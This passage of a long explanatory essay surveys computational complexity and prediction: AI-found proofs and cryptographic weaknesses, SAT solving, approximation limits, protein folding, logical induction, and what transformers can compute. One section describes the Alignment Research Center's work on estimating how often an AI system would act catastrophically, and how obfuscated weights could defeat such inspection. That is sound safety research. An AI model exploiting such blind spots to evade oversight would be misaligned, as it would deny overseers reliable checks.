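The bound affects one kind of shortcut in simulations. Suppose a simulation tracks n quantities, and each quantity's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values. Multiplying the table of weights by itself gives a table that advances the system two steps at a time. Squaring a table is as hard as multiplying two different ones, up to a constant factor, so producing the two-step table takes about n^2.25 operations in this model. But someone who wants the outcome from only one starting state can apply the original weights twice, which takes about 2n² multiplications.

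OpenAI also determined how many steps a linear circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of n values into its component frequencies. Every operation in a linear circuit forms a weighted sum of earlier values. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps. OpenAI found a method that takes about n√(log n) and proved that no linear circuit can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For a million values, the new method would take about 4.5 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. The lower bound doesn't cover programs that work directly on the values' digits or accept rounding errors.

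### Where this leaves P versus NP

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results didn't include a proof of P ≠ NP. Aaronson noted that it also lacked a proof that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains problems with no polynomial-size circuits. That should be easier to prove for NEXP than for NP, because NEXP is a far larger class.

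After the November results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, Root.cz reports. Several of the new proofs share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs may bring researchers closer but that P versus NP will probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Lance Fortnow, who also believes that P ≠ NP, wrote in December that he saw no good approach to proving it and still didn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines.

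Williams reportedly drew a different lesson from the refutation of ETH, that computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P = NP. The source is weak, because Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* repeats a summary written by Claude. A surprising algorithm is some evidence that others may exist, but this one is very far from polynomial time. Majdoddin proved that one family of algorithms modelled on Anthropic's can't get the running time down to even 2^(n^0.99) steps, so that family can't refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis or show that P = NP.

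### The codes in use

A one-way function has to be hard to reverse on typical inputs, so proving that one exists would require more than proving P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead rely on functions they believe are one-way, such as multiplying two large primes. The refutation of ETH doesn't threaten codes built on these functions, because their keys are far too short for the new algorithms to help break them. Aaronson noticed in October that OpenAI's release didn't include cryptography, and heard that AI companies had quietly begun to test their models on cryptographic problems.

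Within two months, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, a class of running times that includes n^(log n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2ⁿ. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

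On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system that depends on the difficulty of factoring.

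These discoveries weaken the case that particular codes are secure, but one-way functions may still exist. Showing that none exist would require a method for reversing every easily computed function. A practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would provide such a method.

### When quantum computers help

Shor's factoring algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in the remainders of powers. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers need some such structure to gain an exponential advantage, at least when we measure speed by how often an algorithm reads its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the conjecture in November 2026, and that the proof has a Lean version.

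The argument starts from a known fact about quantum algorithms. If one looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The new theorem shows that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary algorithm can therefore imitate the quantum one as follows:

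1. Find the most influential bit and look at its value.
2. Put that value into the polynomial, which leaves a simpler polynomial in the remaining bits.
3. Repeat until the remaining polynomial hardly varies, then use its average as the estimate.

On most inputs, this closely estimates the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes, and the number of looks is only polynomial in T. The theorem doesn't limit the time needed to find the influential bits, so it doesn't show that ordinary computers can match quantum ones in running time. It also doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because inputs with the required repeating pattern are a tiny share of all inputs.

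## What can be predicted when the exact answer costs too much?

Most of the lower bounds so far apply to a solver that must be exactly right on every input. Few forecasters need that. A company that plans delivery routes wants good routes for its own customers' addresses, and it hardly matters if they are 1% too long. A prediction often takes little computation if the solver can give up some exactness or generality, but this has limits, some of which have been proved.

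### Industrial formulas and random ones

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers can solve many formulas with millions of clauses. Engineers use them to check, for instance, whether a chip design can ever reach a faulty state. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity theory implies for machine intelligence, mentions routine uses in computer security, theorem proving and planning.

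Modern solvers learn from failed guesses. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not-a or b), (not-a or not-b or c) and (not-b or not-c), and the solver guesses that a is true. The first clause then forces b to be true, the second forces c to be true, and the third fails. The solver traces the conflict back to its guess and adds the new clause "not-a", so it never tries setting a to true again. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments.

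This works well on industrial formulas because they have structure, though nobody fully understands which structure matters. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested one explanation in 2003. Some formulas have a small set of variables, which they called a backdoor, and once the solver sets these correctly, the rest is easy to solve. One planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables had a backdoor of only 12.

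Random formulas lack this structure. To make a random 3-SAT formula, we pick three variables for each clause and negate each one with probability one half. Any given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable, so random formulas with more clauses than that rarely have a solution. Most random formulas already have no solution above about 4.27 clauses per variable, but a few have very many, which keeps the average above 1 until 5.2.

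The hardest random formulas are near this threshold. Formulas with far fewer clauses have many solutions, so a solver soon finds one, while in formulas with far more, a solver reaches contradictions after a few guesses. Some methods find solutions to random formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, but solvers struggle to prove that a formula near the threshold has no solution if it has more than several hundred variables.

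Part of this difficulty has been proved without relying on any unproved assumption. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for almost all random formulas above the threshold, any proof that no solution exists must be exponentially long if it uses only resolution, the rule that combines two clauses into a new one. The learning method described above uses only resolution, so it must take exponential time on these formulas. Lower bounds for typical inputs are rarely proved, but this one covers only one family of algorithms, and a solver that uses other rules of inference might avoid it.

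### Near-optimal answers

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

Researchers can know this without knowing the shortest tour because they can calculate a length that no tour can beat. Every tour uses two links at each city, so adding up its links city by city counts each link twice. No tour can therefore be shorter than half the sum of the two shortest links at every city. Researchers use much tighter bounds of this kind, and their best tour can exceed the shortest one by at most the gap between its length and the bound.

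A guarantee for every possible input is harder to get, and how hard depends on the distances. If they can be arbitrary, even guaranteeing a tour no more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest is NP-hard. Deciding whether a network of n points has a round trip that visits each point once, using only existing links, is an NP-complete problem. Suppose every existing link has length 1 and every missing link has length 1,000n. A round trip along existing links has length n, and any other tour is more than 1,000 times as long. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would therefore solve the NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any other factor.

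Real distances don't behave like this, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The table shows how much this property helps and includes two other problems for comparison.

| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest tour, points on a plane | Any chosen percentage above the optimum | The exact optimum |
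| Shortest tour, no detour beats a direct route | About 50% above the optimum | Within about 0.8% of the optimum |
| Shortest tour, arbitrary distances | No fixed factor, if P ≠ NP | Any fixed factor |
| Satisfying as many 3-SAT clauses as possible | 7/8 of the maximum | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Largest set of unjoined points in a network | Almost nothing | Within a factor of n^0.99 |

The fourth row is MAX-3SAT, where each clause has three different variables. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple algorithm guarantees at least this fraction by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

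In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more clauses than random guessing does on average. This holds even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause. If a large formula has 8,000 clauses, guessing satisfies about 7,000. A polynomial-time algorithm that satisfied at least 7,100 whenever all 8,000 could be satisfied together, and at least the same share for longer formulas, would show that P = NP.

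The proof depends on rewriting certificates for NP problems so that checking a few bits can reveal an error. A checker uses a fixed random procedure to pick three bits of the rewritten certificate, then tests one condition on them. If the original claim is true, some certificate passes every possible test; otherwise, every certificate fails at least almost an eighth of them. Each test is a 3-SAT clause, so the tests together form a formula in which either all the clauses can be satisfied at once or at most barely more than 7/8 can. An algorithm that could satisfy noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses in any satisfiable formula could therefore be used to tell true claims from false ones. If P ≠ NP, the Unique Games Conjecture implies similarly exact limits for many other constraint problems.

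NP-complete problems are equally hard to solve exactly, up to a polynomial, but they differ greatly in how well we can approximate them. We therefore need a separate theorem or an experiment to know whether an approximate forecast is feasible. The same applies when we predict less than the full state. Some simplified forecasts of the coarse-grained cellular automata were informative, but others contained almost no information.

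### Why protein folding turned out to be predictable

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Yet many proteins of this size fold within seconds.

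Theorists studied a simplified version in which the chain has two kinds of bead, water-repelling and water-attracting. The chain has to lie along the lines of a grid without crossing itself, and the best shape is the one with the most contacts between water-repelling beads that aren't neighbours on the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast approximation algorithm for three dimensions, which always finds a shape with at least three eighths of the maximum number of contacts.

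Many people took protein folding as an example of a problem computers would never master. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who listed some cases of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems he expected to slow self-improving AI.

In 2020, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network, in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error almost three times as large.

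This doesn't conflict with the 1998 theorems that no fast algorithm folds every sequence of beads correctly unless P = NP. The hard sequences encode a packing puzzle or something similar, and natural proteins are a tiny, unusual subset of all possible sequences. A chain that got stuck in one wrong shape after another would be useless to a cell, so evolution mostly kept chains that fold quickly and reliably. The hard sequences presumably wouldn't fold quickly as physical molecules either. Even some natural proteins clump into fibres that are more stable than their working shape, so physical folding doesn't always reach the most stable shape.

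AlphaFold also avoids much of the computation by using information that the theorems leave out. It compares the protein with related sequences from other species. If two positions touch in the folded shape, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. The network learned how to use these patterns from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

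AlphaFold also estimates how reliable its prediction is at each position. In its first predictions for all human proteins, about 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, so no single structure would be correct.

### Where structure prediction still fails

Predicting the structure of ordinary single-domain proteins (those that fold as one compact unit) is close to solved. The 2024 CASP assessors reported in 2025 that entrants, as a group, had found the overall fold of every target. The remaining failures mostly involve structures for which there are fewer clues from evolution or the databases.

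Antibodies are one example. An antibody and its target usually have no long shared evolutionary history, so there are few paired mutations to learn from. Fatima Hitawala and Jeffrey Gray found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3, run once per case, gave the wrong arrangement for more than half of the antibody complexes they tested.

In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the way small molecules, such as drugs, bind to proteins. They used about 2,600 complexes that laboratories had published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the complexes became less similar to those in the training data.

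Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a more direct test the same year. They took a protein that binds the molecule ATP and changed the amino acids in the binding pocket so that ATP should no longer bind. The programs often still placed ATP in the pocket, even when bulky amino acids filled the space. This is fairly strong evidence that the programs rely more on resemblance to known complexes than on the physics of binding. Relying on resemblance works for proteins like those already measured, but it gives no reason to expect success on arbitrary sequences.

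### Putting a price on an unproved statement

Sometimes we can only guess the result of a calculation that nobody has done, and say how confident we are. Ordinary probability theory can't handle this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

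*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement. It describes a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30¢ corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow but reliable program publishes more theorems, and the market sets a price for every statement, including those the program won't prove or disprove until much later.

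Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each is a program that chooses its trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50¢, a trader could buy a share every day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50¢ a day forever.

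A trader can also profit from statements that are never settled. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20¢ and ten of B at 30¢, for $5 in total. If the program later proves "A or B", the shares must be worth at least $10 together, even if nobody finds out which of the two is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run a logical inductor, a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each trader less weight than the one before it, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If the combined trader would buy a share at 0¢ and sell it at $1, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

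The main consequence is that prices come to reflect any pattern that a polynomial-time program can exploit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the one before. The statements "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down. If their prices kept dropping below 95¢, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish and collect at least 5¢ of profit. So for large enough n, the market must price the n-th statement close to $1 by day n, even if the n-th run won't finish for another billion years.

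This doesn't violate the time hierarchy theorem, because the market is only guaranteed to learn patterns eventually, with no guarantee about any particular program. It can also handle statements designed to defeat it, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50¢". If the price were clearly lower than 50¢, the statement would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and they would sell, so the price settles close to 50¢. A predictor that had to answer yes or no would be wrong, as in Turing's diagonal argument, but the market can set a price in between.

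### A distant digit of π

Let the n-th statement be "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". Writing the statement takes about n symbols, but computing the digit by known methods takes at least about 10ⁿ steps. On day 100, the market must price a claim about digit number 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody will ever compute.

Suppose the market keeps charging 15¢ for such claims. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells 100 shares takes in $15 and pays out about $10. The trader can limit its losses and keep profiting forever by staking only a small part of its funds each time. If the market keeps charging 5¢, a trader profits by buying instead. The price on day n must therefore approach 10¢ as n grows.

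The market must also keep the prices of related claims consistent. If the ten claims that the digit is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 together cost only 90¢, a trader could buy one share of each and be sure of collecting $1.

This assumes that no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual. If such a rule exists, a trader will use it and the prices will adjust. The assumption is very plausible but unproved. Mathematicians don't even know whether each digit makes up a tenth of π's digits in the long run.

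### Why logical induction isn't practical

The same example shows how slow this learning can be. Suppose the theorem-publishing program does one step of calculation per day, and a cautious trader keeps only one bet open at a time. A bet made on day 2 concerns digit number 100, so the trader learns the result around day 100. Its next bet concerns digit number 10^100, so it learns that result around day 10^100. A cleverer trader would keep many bets open, but the theorem sets no deadline by which prices must become good.

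No algorithm can compute, for every provable statement and every margin, a deadline after which the statement's price stays within that margin of $1. Suppose one could. The price of an unprovable statement settles somewhere below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then determine whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, since one of them must turn up. But no algorithm can determine this for every statement.

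The requirement also doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. We could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the market would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently, and they note that it doesn't select which questions to work on. Logical induction is an impressive definition of good guessing because so many sensible properties follow from one condition, but we can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular guess made today.

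Later work has extended the idea to decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) describes agents that face a series of choices, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. They keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choice gives the highest reward, and follow the ones whose reward predictions prove accurate. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests that logical induction could help a program facing an unfamiliar program whose code it can read. The first program could estimate how likely the other is to cooperate before it has time to prove anything.

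Levine also describes how two programs can predict each other with less computation, without simulating each other forever. Each program runs the other's code and responds to the result, but with some small probability it acts without simulating. If that probability is 5%, a chain of nested simulations ends after about 20 levels on average.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

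One way mathematicians make good guesses is to assume that two things are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2.

A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². They are not quite independent, though. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 32% overall. Adding up the corrected probabilities predicts 8,248 twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) below a million, and the actual number is 8,169. Below ten billion, the prediction is 27,411,417 and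 the actual number is 27,412,679. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The method can also fail completely. For x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. How reliable such an estimate is depends on how thoroughly we have looked for connections like this between the numbers.

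An estimate that assumes independence can still give a probability for questions that no computer could settle by brute force. SHA-256, for example, is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Checking every 256-bit input to see whether any produces an output of all zeros would take 2^256 runs. But if each input independently has a 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this general kind for more than 75% of the problems, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously.

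They wanted a program that could do this reliably, which they called a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it would always give an answer, and it would revise that answer when given a new argument.

An obvious design for an estimator, guessing the midpoint of whatever range anyone has proved, can give inconsistent estimates. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2 for each, which makes 2 in total. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 1, and a sensible guess for each is 1/4.

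Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the total of its guesses for the terms, it should accept ordinary proofs, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its guesses. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

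### Does every surprising pattern have an explanation?

Assuming independence is a sensible way to guess only if someone could point out a reason whenever the assumption fails. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano and colleagues worked, tried to turn this principle into an exact conjecture.

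Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers circuits that reversibly scramble 3n bits. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random scrambler, about 1,000 of these should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none do is about 1 in 10^445. If a circuit nevertheless has no such inputs, something about its construction is presumably responsible.

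The conjecture is that there is a fast checker that accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, but rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most theorists doubt that, so allowing the 1% of exceptions is important. Even if the conjecture is true, some explanations may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

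### Estimating what a network does without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in tests. The usual method is to run the system on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this takes too many runs when they are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing the disaster once would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate all three chances, which we can then multiply to get the chance of disaster.

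The goal is an estimator that reasons from the system's structure and does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. By late 2025 ARC had methods for several kinds of random problem. One estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and another estimates the permanent of a random table of 1s and −1s. Both give approximate answers for typical cases, so they don't contradict the hardness of the exact problems.

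Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did the same for a basic type of neural network with random weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The task is to find the network's average output over random inputs.

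The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the values in each layer from that of the layer before, without running the network on any input. For each layer it tracks the averages, then the correlations between pairs of values, then finer statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more statistics gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

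For a network with n values per layer and an error of ε, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps. The new method takes about n/ε² if ε is no larger than about 1/n and the number of layers is fixed. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 values, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was also better at estimating rare events. However, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the new method often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

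The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest to improve the method, and the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 values (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). *predicting a network without running*, an August account by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that estimates from formulas alone lost to sampling on carefully spaced inputs. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come about fifth. In the entrant's own tests, formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers in networks 64 values wide, and still beat it beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. These findings predate the official results.

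Trained networks are a bigger obstacle. With random weights, the finer statistics are small and the method can leave most of them out. Training can make particular ones important, and the estimator would need information about which ones. ARC hopes to supply this as "advice" collected during training.

Cryptography gives a reason to record a network's structure during training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be no better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes recording each new piece of structure as training creates it. It also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this.

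## Do these limits show up in today's language models?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 96 in a large model. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, so the number of successive steps depends only on the number of layers and doesn't increase for a harder question. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) measured the total work done by a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an equation.

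### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that anything a transformer can compute in a single pass lies in TC0. This class contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve in a fixed number of successive steps, however long the input is. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. TC0 lies inside NC, which allows the number of steps to grow slowly with the input. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

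TC0 includes multiplication and sorting, but probably not some simple tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example equivalent to shuffling five cups. The prompt lists n shuffles, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. Doing the shuffles one by one is easy, but nobody knows how to solve this task for every n with circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. A network could memorise the answers instead, but five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 120^10, or about 6 × 10^20, possible lists of ten shuffles.

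Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that no transformer can evaluate every logic circuit in one pass, provided that TC0 is smaller than P, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. This limit concerns exact answers on inputs that may be arbitrarily long, so a network with many layers may still handle every case of practical size. As Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out, the theorem also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, which language models do whenever they write more than one token.

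### Writing the steps down

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A 96-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens goes through 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 successive layers. In the cup example, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so each pass needs to apply only one shuffle to the latest arrangement.

Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that how much chain of thought helps depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for a polynomial number of tokens, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the unlimited case.

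| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory, a class close to TC0 |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

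The proofs for the last two rows make the transformer imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. On the next pass, the transformer uses these records to find what the machine last wrote in the current cell, then computes the next step. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

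### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues proposed that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more successive steps of computation, not just more parallel computation. They compare this to sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people don't help much with a hard one because each blank depends on others. This is true even if the hard puzzle takes no more total work than a stack of easy ones.

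Some researchers call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC. If P and NC differ, every P-complete problem is inherently serial, including predicting Rule 110. The researchers also constructed decision problems in which even a nearly optimal strategy requires inherently serial computation.

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate images, and sometimes text, by removing noise over many rounds. If one round of the network lies in TC0 and the output size is fixed, a well-trained diffusion model can't reliably solve any problem outside TC0, even with infinitely many rounds. The rounds converge on an answer too quickly to add up to a long computation. In experiments they cite, image quality stopped improving at about 300 rounds, and a language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

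Their claim that real tasks such as mathematical reasoning and physical simulation are inherently serial is a conjecture, which they support with other groups' experiments. In one, a network controlling a simulated humanoid did better with 8 layers of 256 units than with 4 layers of 4,096. In another, language models scored higher on four mathematics benchmarks by writing one long chain of reasoning than by taking a majority vote over shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

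This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A majority vote is a poor use of parallel computation, because the separate attempts can't share partial results. Liu and colleagues also overstate what P-completeness implies when they write that Rule 110 has no shortcuts, since P-completeness rules out drastic parallel shortcuts at most. And a school mathematics problem usually has fewer than ten steps, so we can infer little about it from the hardness of arbitrarily long problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases may be easier, that approximate answers may be good enough, and that the practical benefit of serial computation still needs measuring.

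### Tasks that cost more than one pass

Sikka and Sikka tried to derive a much stricter limit from the time hierarchy theorem. A transformer does about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the number of values that represent each token. The theorem implies that some tasks take more operations than this. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes at least n³ operations, for some n below N. They add that one AI agent can't check another's work on such tasks.

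It is true that no model can do a task in fewer operations than the task requires. But their own examples don't establish that these particular tasks are costly enough:

- They say that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens are possible with a vocabulary of n, because listing them all takes n^k steps. But the number is simply n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.
- They say that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes too long because the schoolbook method needs n³ steps. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula the model does at least 4n⁴ operations.
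- They say that checking whether a tour of 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10^17 others. A standard method that stores the best route through each subset of cities takes about 400 million steps.

The larger problem is that N² × d isn't a limit for a model that can keep writing. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit by writing many tokens before they answer, because each pass still does the same small amount of computation. But every long computation consists of small steps, and one step of a Turing machine is far simpler than one pass through a transformer. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This objection is sounder, but it makes the limit depend on the token budget. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a version of the time hierarchy theorem for written steps, in which a slightly larger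 budget lets transformers solve strictly more problems.

A model that can run code has a much higher limit. It can write a short program that multiplies two tables of any size, and the computer running it does the n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. Even without tools, a model that can't finish a task can say that it hasn't finished instead of making up an answer.

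### The Tower of Hanoi

As further evidence, Sikka and Sikka cited *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of n disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

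The largest disk can move from one peg to another only when all the other disks are on the third peg. So the solver must move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, the next values are 3, 7 and 15, and in general M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move |
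| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million |

The Tower of Hanoi takes exponential time only because its solution is exponentially long. Any single move is easy to predict. The smallest disk moves at every odd-numbered step, the second smallest at steps divisible by 2 but not 4, the third smallest at steps divisible by 4 but not 8, and so on. Step 1,000,000 is divisible by 64 but not 128, so the seventh-smallest disk moves.

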